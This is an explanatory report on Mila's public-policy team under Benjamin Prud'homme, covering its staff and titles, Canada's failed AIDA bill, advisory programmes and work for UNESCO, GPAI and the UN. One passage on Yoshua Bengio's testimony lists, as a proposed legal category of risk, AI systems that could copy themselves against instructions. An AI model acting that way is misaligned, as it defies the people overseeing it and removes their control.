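# Mila's policy, safety and global affairs team under Benjamin Prud'homme

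## Who is on the team and what it is responsible for

Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, is a research institute in Montreal that specialises in machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from data. Benjamin Prud'homme, a lawyer and one of Mila's vice-presidents, leads its team working on public policy, government relations and international affairs. The team advises governments, trains officials and writes for international bodies about how to govern AI.

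### The institute

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, founded Mila in 1993. Its professors come mainly from the Université de Montréal, McGill University, Polytechnique Montréal and HEC Montréal, and also from four other Quebec institutions. At the end of 2025 it had more than 1,500 researchers and staff and 131 industry partnerships, 30% of them with businesses outside Canada, according to Mila's *Canadian AI Going Global* (2025). Most of these people are academics. *Leading in a New Era*, Mila's impact report for 2024-25, lists 197 faculty members and 1,222 student researchers, which leaves room for only a modest salaried staff. A news report that refers only to "Mila" may mean the chief executive, a professor with independent views, or the policy team, and none of them necessarily speaks for the others.

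Much of Mila's money is public. Mila, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton are the three National AI Institutes in the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) runs for the federal government. Mila reported income of about $57.2 million, from sources including government grants, industry contracts and leasing. It reported expenses of about $54.7 million, not counting some $2.6 million that it spent on LawZero, Bengio's AI safety nonprofit. The federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, is also contributing to a new computing cluster at Mila between 2025-26 and 2028-29, under an agreement recorded in its *Grants and Contributions*.

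McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* that Quebec's government gave Mila $36 million in February 2026. By September, Ottawa had also made Mila responsible for the open-source part of its national AI strategy and was negotiating new funding with Mila for that work. Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, would say only that the sum was "in the tens of millions". The policy team therefore advises two governments that also fund its employer. It is unclear how much of the money reaches the team, because Mila's accounts have no separate line for policy work.

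Valérie Pisano is Mila's president and chief executive. Hugo Larochelle, the former head of Google's AI research lab in Montreal, became scientific director in September 2025. He is the permanent replacement for Bengio, who stepped down that March (Hemmadi, 2025, *Mila picks former Google Brain Montreal head as new scientific director*). Bengio stayed on as scientific adviser.

Prud'homme sits on the executive committee with Pisano. In July 2025, Mila's *Leadership Team* page listed six people with "vice president" in their titles, including Prud'homme. Stéphane Létourneau was executive vice-president, and the other four were responsible for academic affairs, talent and ecosystem, AI solutions and technology, and strategy and impact. Pisano also deals with governments. According to Mila, she travelled to France several times in 2025 to build ties between the French and Canadian AI sectors,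 and took part in a Vatican working group on AI and humankind.

### Prud'homme's career

Prud'homme joined the Quebec Bar in 2013 and advised Canada's minister of foreign affairs on human rights and multilateral relations, according to the October 2024 version of his official Mila biography, *Benjamin Prud'homme*. The biography gives no dates for the advisory job. He had probably arrived at Mila by early 2020, because his profile on an April 2024 copy of Mila's staff page is dated March 10, 2020.

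His earliest listed publications concern the COVID-19 pandemic. He co-wrote the 2020 white paper on COVI, a proposed Canadian contact-tracing app. In ordinary contact tracing, health workers phone the people an infected person has met. COVI was meant to let phones do part of this by communicating directly with one another, so that no government or company would hold all the data in one place. A machine-learning model would combine many uncertain clues to estimate how likely each user was to be infected, and the app would base its advice on that estimate. Data stripped of identifying details would help epidemiologists model the spread of the disease.

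The white paper covered ethics and privacy as well as engineering, and warned that such an app could lead to stigma or the abuse of personal data. Who wrote which part is not public, so crediting the legal passages to Prud'homme would be a guess. But he did remain interested in the subject. A later version of Mila's *Benjamin Prud'homme* page, from November 2026, also lists a paper on the privacy limits of decentralised contact-tracing apps among his publications.

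Prud'homme is an expert in the OECD.AI network and the United Nations Consultative Network of AI Experts, and a member of UNESCO's AI Ethics Experts Without Borders. He previously served as an expert for a UN Broadband Commission working group on AI capacity building. He also sits on the boards of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, Legal Aid in Montreal, and the Observatoire québécois des inégalités, which studies inequality.

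He holds these positions as an individual, and a seat in an expert network is little evidence of how much work it involves or whether anyone takes the advice. In 2024 Mila described his focus as AI governance, especially in multilateral forums, together with human rights and the inclusion of marginalised communities. The positions fit that focus, as does his work on a UNESCO book and on an equality project for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body.

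### What he is responsible for

The October 2024 biography lists four areas under Prud'homme: AI governance and policy, learning and literacy, responsible AI, and a portfolio of applied projects called "AI for Good". His profile on the OECD's AI website, *Benjamin Prud'Homme*, listed the same four in May 2026. Mila's own biography of him had dropped the list by November 2026, perhaps only because the newer text is brief. The best description of his portfolio is therefore two years old, since the OECD may have kept an old copy.

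The team's governance and policy work includes an effort with CIFAR to connect policymakers with AI researchers. It also used to include a fellowship for policy specialists.

The learning and literacy work consists of courses, mostly for people who are not AI researchers. One of the longer-running courses is AI Policy Compass, which Mila offers with the training academy of the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank. It is for leaders and policy professionals from federal, provincial and municipal government, companies, universities and nonprofits, according to the Public Policy Forum's *AI Policy Compass*. Participants learn the basics of AI and survey its current and emerging uses, then study its risks and opportunities and how different countries are regulating it.

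The autumn 2023 edition gives a sense of the scale. As set out in Mila's *AI Policy Compass* programme, it consisted of three half-days:

- October 17, in Montreal: key concepts and applications of AI.
- October 31, online: opportunities and risks.
- November 7, in Ottawa: emerging responses and solutions.

That comes to about twelve and a half hours, enough for an official to follow a debate about AI rules and ask better questions, but hardly enough to judge a technical safety claim without help. Mila and the Forum have also offered an edition in Ottawa only for policy professionals, described in the Public Policy Forum's *AI Policy Compass for Policy Professionals*. Mila's website menu still listed the course in November 2026.

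Mila reported that TRAIL, a programme on responsible AI for professionals, had 162 participants in three cohorts in 2025. Custom courses reached another 244 people, including judges and public servants, and 41 attended a five-day summer school on responsible AI and human rights. Mila's headline figure for the year is 9,677 learners, but that includes people who attended conferences, so the number who took a course of any depth was probably far smaller.

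The team's responsible AI work includes a consulting service. Its advisers examine clients' AI products for unintended harms and suggest technical or procedural ways to reduce them. They have helped the City of Vaudreuil-Dorion, west of Montreal, deploy chatbots that answer residents' questions, and have worked with BrainBox AI on virtual assistants for building engineers.

The applied projects are software rather than policy. Allia, for example, is an AI agent that helps families of autistic children fill in applications for financial aid, many of which fail because information is missing. Mila's AI4Humanity Studio has been developing it with industrial partners since February 2025. Mila launched the studio that year, along with one for climate and one for AI safety. It is not clear whether the studios report to Prud'homme. The 2024 description of his job seems to cover at least Allia, but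 it predates the studios, and Mila's account of them does not mention him.

### The staff

Mila's main pages about its policy team don't list the members, so membership has to be inferred from job titles, conference programmes and report bylines. Mila's name for the group also varies. In its impact report, Mila credits an "AI Governance Team" with helping to write a guide for Quebec's ministry of higher education, but names none of its members.

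Anna Jahn was the most senior person, after Prud'homme, with "policy" in her title. When the first policy fellows arrived in 2025, Mila quoted her as its senior director of public policy and inclusion, and that September she spoke about the future of public administration at ALL IN, a large AI conference in Montreal. She had left by January 2026, when Mila listed her on the programme of its AI policy conference as executive director of the Centre for Media, Technology, and Democracy at McGill. Nobody on that programme had her old title, and it is unclear who, if anyone, took over her duties.

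The same programme gives the roles of three colleagues:

- Sally Guy was head of government relations. She hosted the conference and moderated a panel on trust and democracy.
- Isadora Hellegren led the policy fellowship and gave opening remarks with Prud'homme. The fellowship ended later in 2026, according to Mila's *AI Policy Fellowship Publications*, so she may well have a different role now.
- Henri Vilandré was a policy adviser and moderated the online discussion.

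Vilandré also wrote a report with Jahn and Noah Oder on AI and the cultural sector, after a roundtable that Mila held with the Department of Canadian Heritage. Mila's *AI Governance, Policy and Inclusion* page lists all three as authors but gives no job title for Oder, who may have been an employee, a student or an outside contributor.

Guy and Vilandré probably work under Prud'homme, since he leads the kind of work that includes government relations and policy advice, but none of these titles comes with a reporting line. It is less clear whether Shingai Manjengwa, senior director of education and development in January 2026, reports to him. Education sounds like the "learning and literacy" in Prud'homme's portfolio, but Manjengwa could just as easily report to Mila's vice-president for talent and ecosystem. It is also unclear whether Lynnsey Chartrand, the head of Indigenous initiatives,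 reports to Prud'homme, though her field overlaps with his interest in inclusion.

### The changing titles

Prud'homme's title has changed at least once. Every version begins with "vice-president", but only some include "safety". Mila's French biography, *Benjamin Prud'homme*, gives the same title as the English one, using "sécurité", which can mean either safety or security.

| Date | Rest of the title | Where it appeared |
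|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Policy, Society and Global Affairs | Mila, staff page |
| October 2024 | Policy, Safety and Global Affairs | Mila, biography |
| July 2025 | Policy, Safety and Global Affairs | Mila, leadership page |
| January 2026 | Public Policy and Global Affairs; also Policy and Global Affairs | Mila, conference programme |
| May 2026 | Policy, Safety and Global Affairs | *Benjamin Prud'Homme*, OECD website |
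| November 2026 | Policy, Safety and Global Affairs | Mila, biography |

The change from "Society" to "Safety" in Prud'homme's title in 2024 looks deliberate, since the new wording then appeared in several places. His October 2024 biography, which already used the new title, gave him the four areas described above, and safety is not one of them. Some of that work relates to safety in a broad sense, such as finding harms in a client's product. The title alone is not evidence that he directs technical safety research, which at Mila is the responsibility of professors and, since 2025, a separate studio.

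The missing word in January 2026 is weaker evidence, because the conference programme has the title in two different forms on the same page, which suggests shorthand. The November 2026 biography isn't strong evidence for the longer title either. In it, Mila still called Bengio's global review the "International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI", although the review had been published as the *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. Parts of the biography are clearly old, and the title could be one of them.

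Mila also renamed its web page for this work. The page was called "AI Governance, Public Policy and Safety" in November 2025 and "AI Governance, Policy and Inclusion" a year later. The loss of "Public" means little, because the French menu that accompanies Mila's *Rapport d'impact 2025-2026* still has "politiques publiques". "Inclusion" was not new, as Jahn had the word in her title while the page still had its old name. It also fits the site's present layout, where Mila places two training programmes under this heading: the AI4Good Lab, for women and gender-diverse people, and Indigenous Pathfinders in AI.

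Mila has given no reason for removing "Safety" from the heading. It may have wanted to keep the word for its new AI Safety Studio, or to make it less prominent in its public image. The work under the heading did not change to match. Most of the introductory text is the same in both versions, including a passage on safeguards and risk mitigation, and the renamed page features a paper on AI assurance, the testing and documentation meant to show that a system is safe enough for a given use.

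## Canadian AI legislation and advice to governments

Mila has tried to influence Canadian AI policy by publicly backing a federal AI bill and by advising officials, mostly in private. Its support for the bill is better documented, but the people on record about it are mainly Yoshua Bengio and other professors. The policy team's involvement is easier to find in the advisory work.

### What AIDA would have required

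François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The other parts would have replaced the federal privacy law for businesses and created a privacy tribunal.

AIDA's main duties would have applied only to "high-impact" AI systems. Companies developing or deploying one would have had to identify and reduce its risks, document their work, give the public some information and follow some rules on data. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, later gave MPs this summary, recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*. She described the planned oversight as mostly light. The act would not have applied to the federal public service, the defence department or the security agencies.

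The bill left the definition of "high-impact" and most other details for cabinet to set later by regulation. The government argued that this would let the rules keep up with the technology, because cabinet can change a regulation without taking a new bill through Parliament. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT five months after Champagne introduced the bill gave this argument some force, since a definition written in June 2022 might well have missed systems of that kind.

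The drawback was that MPs would be voting on a law without knowing whom it covered. Scassa called this a "blank cheque" in an interview for IT World Canada's *Canadian experts urge Parliament to pass AI law fast*, and doubted that making regulations was especially agile. The government expected to need at least two years after the bill passed to finish the regulations.

### The April 2023 letter

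By spring 2023 the bill was moving slowly, and both businesses and digital-rights groups were criticising it. On April 14, Champagne held what he called an "emergency meeting" of his AI advisory council in Montreal. Bengio co-chaired the council.

A Mila executive asked for signatures on an open letter supporting AIDA in an email whose date is not public. Hemmadi (2023) quoted the email in *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa's proposed AI law*, an article in The Logic, a Canadian business news site. The executive wrote that the minister was concerned and had "solicited the support" of the council on Bill C-27. The executive also warned that opposition tactics were delaying the bill and that it could slip to 2024 unless Parliament adopted it before the summer.

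The email connects the letter to the minister's wish for support. It does not prove that Champagne asked Mila for a letter, because the request it mentions went to the council. Government relations is part of the work Prud'homme leads, but the email is not evidence about him, because Hemmadi did not name the executive and Mila had others who dealt with Ottawa.

According to the email, the signatories on Mila's list of supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who was then chief scientific adviser at the Vector Institute, and the chief executives of National Bank, Cirque du Soleil and other large companies. None of them was on the published list. A Mila spokesperson said that Hinton had withdrawn and that the organisers had chosen a short list of people from the AI sector instead. The published account includes no reason for his withdrawal.

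The letter came out on April 18 and had 78 signatories when The Logic reported on it. They included Bengio, several professors from the Université de Montréal and the University of Alberta, the heads of AI companies such as AltaML and Canvass AI, and partners at a law firm. They asked MPs to support AIDA "strongly and urgently" and to adopt it before the summer.

They argued mainly that AI was developing too quickly for Canada to wait, and that AIDA offered a framework that later regulations and standards could update. They also saw a commercial advantage in acting early, since foreign buyers might turn to Canadian companies for AI they could trust.

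There were at least two versions of the text. In the one that Michael Geist, an internet law professor at the University of Ottawa, quoted on his blog, the signatories expected a parliamentary committee to amend the bill and asked parties to "move AIDA forward" before the summer, a much smaller request than adopting it. It is unclear which version came first or whether all the signatories had seen the same one.

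Geist agreed that Canada needed AI rules but thought AIDA contained too little to be worth rushing. The government had held no full public consultation and had needed to publish a companion document to explain what it intended. The timetable also looked impossible to him, because the House of Commons had at most 43 sitting days left before the summer and C-27 was really three bills, each needing hearings. Geist wanted the government to drop AIDA, pass privacy reform first and start again on AI with a proper consultation.

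Scassa had a different objection, which was that AIDA put the minister responsible for promoting AI in charge of enforcing the law. That minister would have a reason to go easy on the industry, and more detail in later regulations would not remove the conflict. Scassa sat on Champagne's advisory council and had seen the letter but had not signed it. She also rejected the idea that Canada gained much from being early: "There aren't any prizes—it's not a race."

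The House sent C-27 to committee on April 24, six days after the letter appeared. The letter probably made little difference to that, because the House had already scheduled the debate. Geist was right about the timetable, as the committee was still hearing witnesses ten months later.

### Bengio's testimony and the end of the bill

Bengio was one of them. He appeared before the House industry committee in February 2024 as Mila's scientific director, and his statement is in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #108 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He supported AIDA broadly and thought an imperfect law that regulators could adapt was better than none. But he also wanted three changes:

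- **A registry that would start at once.** Developers of systems above a certain level of capability would report to the government on their safety measures and tests. A regulator would use the information to set conditions for future permits.
- **A wider definition of "high-impact".** It would include threats to national security and society, such as systems that could easily help someone design weapons or cyberattacks, manipulate people as well as a human can, or copy themselves against instructions.
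- **Duties before deployment.** Developers would have to register a system and demonstrate its safety before they had finished training it.

The first change addressed a weakness that critics had pointed out in 2023. Bengio said enforcement was about two years away under the existing plan, so some requirements had to apply as soon as the law passed. The letter's case for speed had left out this delay. Even if AIDA had been adopted by the summer of 2023, Canadians would have had no working rules until about 2025.

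Champagne had by then proposed amendments that listed types of high-impact systems, including AI used in employment decisions and biometrics, and added general-purpose systems. Rick Perkins, a Conservative MP, worried that the general-purpose category was too broad, and mentioned a company in his riding that was training AI to tell scallops from surf clams. Bengio replied that general-purpose systems could be the most dangerous if people misused them. He added that stricter oversight would also encourage companies to build specialised systems, which he considered much safer.

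Bengio spoke in the first person and did not mention the policy team in his opening statement. Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal affiliated with Mila, testified as an individual. She also wanted a law urgently, but she asked for an AI commissioner who would be fully independent of the industry department and able to impose fines. Her request was close to Scassa's objection to the letter.

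By September 2024 Bengio thought AIDA was "probably not going to go through". Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Yoshua Bengio says proposed federal AI law stalling is 'unfortunate'* that Bengio blamed technology lobbies for turning researchers, investors and startup founders against regulation. The bill failed in January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended all unfinished business.

The bill had been before Parliament for two and a half years, so prorogation explains when it failed better than why. Lobbying may well have slowed it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) recalls strong criticism from technology companies that feared AIDA would be stricter than the European Union's AI Act. Scassa put more weight on the lack of consultation, which she said had created misconceptions that made the bill hard to advance. The two explanations are compatible, because the bill left so much unspecified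 that opponents could easily describe it as either ineffective or extreme.

### Federal law since AIDA

Canada still has no general AI law. On June 4, 2026, Mark Carney's government launched a five-year national AI strategy, promising new legislation, investments and programmes (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, 2026). Lawyers interviewed for Mach's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* (2026) expected the government to put AI safeguards into several laws instead of reviving AIDA.

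The first two bills followed within days. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, concerns online harms and children's safety. Bill C-36 would reform privacy law and includes provisions on automated decision-making, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The same new commission would enforce both bills, the firm writes in *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. In July 2026, C-36 was awaiting second-reading debate, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026).

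The two bills' privacy and online-harms rules deal with how organisations use AI on people. They don't replace the registry Bengio wanted, which would have covered the most capable systems before anyone used them. For those systems, the government is now looking to international measures. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said on December 3 that a global AI safety board was urgent (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

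Companies already face some rules on AI, including existing privacy law, and a federal directive has governed automated decisions in the public service since 2019. Scassa told MPs at an industry committee meeting in the present Parliament that much of this was voluntary or hard for outsiders to notice. None of the six witnesses at that meeting represented Mila. One meeting is little evidence of Mila's absence, however, and Bengio, by then its scientific adviser, testified to the Senate in 2026.

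Carney also has a new National Council on Artificial Intelligence. Bengio is one of its 13 members, according to *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Nichols, 2026). Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive, is probably another, because the article's tags name exactly 13 people besides Carney, including her but not Prud'homme. If those 13 are the members, Mila's most direct access to the prime minister is through its founder and its chief executive.

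### Answering officials' questions

The policy team has a clearer role in AI Insights for Policymakers, which Mila runs with CIFAR. Its premise is that officials have to make decisions about AI with little technical help and no obvious scientist to call. Policymakers at any level of Canadian government and people affiliated with policy organisations can use the programme, according to CIFAR (2024). They need no particular knowledge of AI.

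Officials can use two services. At free "office hours", they discuss a problem with a group of experts, in person or online. In "policy feasibility testing", they bring a draft policy and the experts examine whether it would work technically. For instance, a ministry planning to require labels on AI-generated images could ask whether the labels would survive editing. This second service seems to have replaced the closed roundtables in an earlier plan. CIFAR's *Call for Experts AI Insights for Policymakers* (2024) described office hours and roundtables where participants could speak without having their remarks attributed to them.

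Mila's *AI Insights for Policymakers* relies on academics, rather than Mila's policy staff, to answer questions. It lists twelve experts, including co-chairs Alissa Centivany, who works on technology law and ethics at Western University, and Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia. Five are affiliated with Mila, including its scientific director, Hugo Larochelle. The others work on subjects including farm data, legal AI and infrastructure security.

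The policy team has organised the meetings. CIFAR's *AI Insights for Policymakers* lists Anna Jahn, who has since left Mila, and Henri Vilandré as Mila's two members of the four-person secretariat. It also lists sessions in Ottawa in October 2025, online in March 2026 and in Montreal in June 2026. The advisory committee includes Mark Schaan, the deputy secretary to the federal cabinet for AI, so at least one very senior official knows the programme well.

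Neither Mila nor CIFAR explains on its programme page what officials did with the advice, or gives an example of a question someone asked, a draft the experts tested or a policy that changed. Confidentiality could explain some of this, since few officials want to publicise the flaws in an early draft. But the organisers could publish the number of sessions or their subjects without embarrassing anyone. Without even that information, readers can't tell whether the service is busy or hardly used.

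### The policy fellowship

Mila's AI Policy Fellowship, which has ended, was meant to produce public advice. Fellows from government, universities and other organisations spent six months working on a policy question with Mila advisers, most of them AI researchers. Mila profiles 13 fellows, whose projects ranged from chatbots for young people to the use of AI in international courts, but it lists publications by only five people. One of those five, Padmapriya Mohan, is not among the profiled fellows. Jahn, Vilandré and Sally Guy from the policy staff supported Mohan.

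Moritz von Knebel, chief of staff at the Institute for Law and AI, started with a broad project on designing institutions to govern AI. The resulting brief, *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, deals only with how regulators can learn from AI companies without coming to serve their interests. David Krueger and Damiano Fornasiere advised him.

The people who best understand advanced AI mostly work for the companies that a regulator would oversee, and those companies pay more than regulators do. A regulator that depends on them risks "capture", or serving private interests instead of the public. Money and job offers can cause this, but von Knebel also describes subtler routes. Officials may come to identify with people in the industry, and companies may overwhelm officials with technical material or show them only the evidence that helps the company.

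He then compares five ways for regulators to get outside expertise:

| Method | What the regulator gains | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision with looser rules | Direct experience of new technology | Favouritism towards the companies taking part |
| Staff exchanges with companies | Expertise inside the regulator | Officials with an eye on their next job |
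| Advisory councils | Advice from several disciplines, quickly and cheaply | Too many industry members, or advice that governments ignore |
| Public consultations | Wide input and public trust | Well-funded groups outweigh everyone else |
| Partnerships with companies and universities | Lasting relationships | Less independence |

The evidence on staff exchanges is mixed. Some studies have found that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which would give officials a reason to be competent and strict. Others have found that commissioners who later joined the industry became friendlier to it in their last year in office. Von Knebel cites the European Union's expert group on AI ethics, which had only four ethicists among its 52 members, as a warning for advisory councils.

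Since every method has a flaw, he recommends combining them and making the regulator strong enough to check what it hears. His six recommendations are to:

- pay technical staff competitively and fund independent research;
- use several sources of expertise, so that none dominates;
- impose safeguards, such as a wait of at least two years before regulators can join a company they oversaw;
- choose methods that leave lasting skills behind;
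- fund public-interest groups to take part in consultations;
- assess each method for capture risks and publish the results.

This is sensible advice, and the comparison supports most of it. But the brief synthesizes existing research, with no budget and no Canadian body assigned to carry out its advice. Because AIDA failed, Canada also had no AI regulator, which would have been the obvious reader. The brief carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Mila's.

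Von Knebel argues that temporary access to experts can make governments more dependent if they don't build their own skills. Mila offers that kind of access through AI Insights, though its courses for officials may offset the problem a little. He also notes that academic partners can have industry ties, as Mila does.

Mila said its AI Policy Conference in January 2026 would offer researchers, officials, companies and civil society groups talks and breakout sessions, in which they would look for solutions for particular sectors. That is a reasonable way to introduce people to one another, but one cannot tell from the programme whether any participants changed a policy afterwards.

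### The cultural data roundtable

Mila's advice to government may be easier to trace in a project with the Department of Canadian Heritage. On October 17 and 18, 2024, Mila hosted a roundtable on a proposed national strategy for cultural data, meaning the books, music, films and other works that developers use to train AI. The year comes from *Canadian cultural data strategy for AI*, published by the Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions (CDCE), which represents Canadian cultural organisations and took part in the roundtable.

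Mila's report *What We Heard* (2024), by Jahn, Vilandré and Noah Oder, lists 35 participants, mostly from artists' unions, publishers, producers' associations and groups that collect royalties. No major AI developer took part, although the agenda included licences that such companies would have to agree to.

The organisers wanted to focus on measures that did not need legislation, because the government was already consulting on copyright and Parliament was still considering AIDA. But participants kept returning to legislation, calling for binding rules that would make developers disclose their training data and label AI-generated content. Without disclosure, they argued, artists could not know that a company had used their work, and so could not negotiate payment for it.

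They preferred voluntary licensing deals, with collective licences to give smaller rights holders more bargaining power. They opposed compulsory licences, which would let companies use a work for a set fee without the creator's consent. Mila also presented a European platform for AI and cultural heritage as a possible model. The idea raised many unanswered questions, and some participants feared that a Canadian version would help train systems that competed with artists.

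They even disputed the project's name, "cultural data strategy", because they thought it treated works as data points. They suggested "cultural sector strategy for AI" instead. They also said that Indigenous knowledge needed a separate process led by Indigenous partners. Mila recorded these objections in its report.

Mila then gave AI experts a summary to test for technical feasibility, and said a policy paper might follow. Mila's list of policy publications includes the roundtable report but no such paper. Canadian Heritage still linked to its announcement of the partnership in *Leaders, creators and innovators come together at Canada's first-ever national summit* (2026), a news release about an AI and culture summit in Banff that March.

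The national strategy came three months after the summit. In *For a Sovereign AI in Canada* (2026), published that July, the CDCE coalition complained that the strategy did not explicitly recognise cultural data. It welcomed a $50 million programme to help creators use AI on their own terms, but did not connect the money to Mila's roundtable. The coalition was also still asking Ottawa for laws on training-data disclosure and the labelling of AI-generated content, both of which participants had requested in Montreal 21 months earlier.

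## Work for international bodies

Mila's international work is easier to attribute than its advice in Canada, because much of it appeared in reports with named contributors. It is harder to prove that anyone used those reports. The best evidence is a G7 document on small businesses that reuses some of Mila's wording almost exactly.

### The UNESCO book

In 2021 Mila and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, called for papers on blind spots in the development of AI. Prud'homme, then executive director of "AI for Humanity", led the project for Mila with Catherine Régis, and Sasha Rubel led it for UNESCO. The resulting collection, *Missing Links in AI Governance* (2023), contains 18 pieces by academics, civil society representatives and innovators.

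Prud'homme and Régis were among the six editors. Régis and another editor, Golnoosh Farnadi, each co-wrote a chapter, so not all the chapters came from outside authors who had answered the call. Kate Crawford's chapter on data came from an existing book, *The Atlas of AI*, according to the contents list in AIhub's *Missing links in AI governance* (2023).

The gaps the contributors identified include AI's effects on Indigenous and LGBTQ2S+ communities and the weak position of southern countries in global AI governance, as summarised in IT World Canada's *The urgent need for better governance of artificial intelligence*. Among those who wrote about industry, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that "Big AI" can centralise decisions and power.

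Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Sasha Costanza-Chock and Joy Buolamwini argued for credible third-party audits of AI systems. A company that audits its own system decides what to examine and can withhold the results. A consultant is more independent but may want to be hired again. Outsiders such as journalists or university researchers are freer to criticise, but they may have no right to see the system's data, and the company can ignore their findings. So outside audits work well only if someone gives the auditors access and makes the company respond.

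Policy staff also helped promote the project. Anna Jahn and Amanda Leal of Mila organised a session on it with Prud'homme and UNESCO staff at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, according to IGF's *Missing Links in AI Governance* (2022).

In Mila's launch announcement, Prud'homme described the contributors' voices as "sometimes optimistic, sometimes discordant". That is a fair aim for a collection, but it meant the book offered governments no single programme to adopt. World Press Freedom Canada later cited it as a call for regulation, including labels on AI-generated content. This suggests that campaigners found the book useful, but not that it changed any law.

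### The equality project

GPAI's working group on responsible AI wanted advice that governments could use to make AI and AI policy more equal. Prud'homme led the project with Paola Ricaurte Quijano, a researcher at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico. Ricaurte was a GPAI expert and Prud'homme an "external lead", according to CEIMIA's *Towards Real Diversity and Gender Equality in Artificial Intelligence*. CEIMIA, a Montreal centre that supports GPAI's work, and Mila each supplied a project manager.

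The team consulted more than 200 people from over 50 countries. Research ICT Africa, a think tank, was a delivery partner. Another partner helped to develop a framework for analysing the regional consultations, as described in IT for Change's *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*. Mila's staff should therefore not be credited with all of the project's conclusions.

The main report and a policy guide came out at an event at Mila on November 26, 2024, according to Research ICT Africa's *Mila, CEIMIA and GPAI launch report and policy guide on gender equality* (2024). The project's central idea was "substantive equality". Formal equality means applying the same rule to everyone, while substantive equality also takes account of people's different circumstances. For example, a hiring system that never sees an applicant's sex but marks down career gaps applies the same rule to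 everyone, yet it would probably reject more women, because women more often take time off to care for children.

Removing the applicant's sex from the data would not fix that system. The project therefore mainly recommended that governments address the causes of inequality by reversing the historical exclusion of some people and communities from AI. They should consider equality throughout a system's life, from design to use, and when they write policy about it. The guide adds steps for putting the recommendations into practice.

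GPAI's *Policy Guide for Implementing Transformative AI Policy Recommendations* names Isadora Hellegren as the person who prepared it. Mila's account of its AI policy conference later listed Hellegren as a senior project manager in public policy research, so the policy team can reasonably claim a large share of this work.

GPAI's member governments did not have to approve the report, and it does not represent their positions. This probably let the experts write more freely, but it also means no government promised to do anything. It is unclear whether any has used the guide.

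### The UN's scientific panel

In January 2025 Mila held a workshop on how the UN should set up its planned Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Mila then published a policy paper recommending ways to make the panel scientifically independent, legitimate and relevant to policy. It is unclear whether anyone at the UN had asked for the paper. It was well timed, since the UN's first draft of the panel's rules is dated March 19, 2025, and Mila was advertising the paper on its website ahead of an event on April 17.

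The UN General Assembly created the panel later that year, and its members first met in March 2026. Mila's summary of the paper lists its three aims but not its individual recommendations, so the panel can be compared only with the aims.

According to Mila, the panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and don't represent governments, companies or institutions. They make no policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, one of the two co-chairs, said recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" it, as quoted in Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026).

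Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not explained how it understood, secured or demonstrated its independence. They have a point, since an expert can serve in a personal capacity and still have an employer or funder with an interest in the findings.

The panel's members come from 37 countries, and the United Nations says its make-up reflects gender, geography and different levels of technological development. But the members are unpaid. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* says this could make it harder for experts in poorer countries to take part.

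The panel produces annual reports and shorter briefs, and presents its findings to governments at a new UN conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It published its preliminary report on July 1, 2026, five days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. One of the report's main findings was that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities.

One drawback of the panel's independence is that officials who accept that finding still have to decide what to do about it. The report also leaves out military AI, and the experts thought the evidence on economic and environmental effects was too uneven for firm conclusions. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that bodies linking science and policy rest on a fragile balance.

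The UN's panel broadly fits Mila's three aims, but that is weak evidence that Mila's paper influenced it, because other groups were also giving advice. The AI Policy Lab (2025) at Umeå University in Sweden, where Tucker and colleagues work, submitted advice to the UN in February 2025 on how to set up and run the panel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) published a design meant to combine scientific rigour, political legitimacy and policy impact, and thanked Anna Jahn for feedback. Mila's policy staff were clearly part of the discussion, but no feature of the panel can be traced to their paper.

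Mila says that "several members of the Mila community" contributed to the July report, but it does not name them. Bengio is a co-chair but is not on the policy team, so his role does not show whether the team contributed.

### Sharing AI tests with the UK

The policy team's most technical proposal is a way for Britain and Canada to use each other's evaluations of AI systems for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies. It appears in *Building Interoperable AI Assurance Between the UK and Canada*, which Mila wrote with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Mila features the paper on its policy page but doesn't name the authors there.

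The model comes from aviation. When a manufacturer sells an aircraft abroad, a bilateral safety agreement can let the importing country's aviation authority avoid repeating many of the tests that the manufacturer's own authority required. The two authorities study each other's methods and agree on which findings they will accept. The importing authority can still look closely at anything new or unusual, and it makes the final decision.

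Such agreements are reliable only if the original tests are. Canada's transport department relied heavily on American findings when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, the department carried out its own review before letting the aircraft fly in Canada again.

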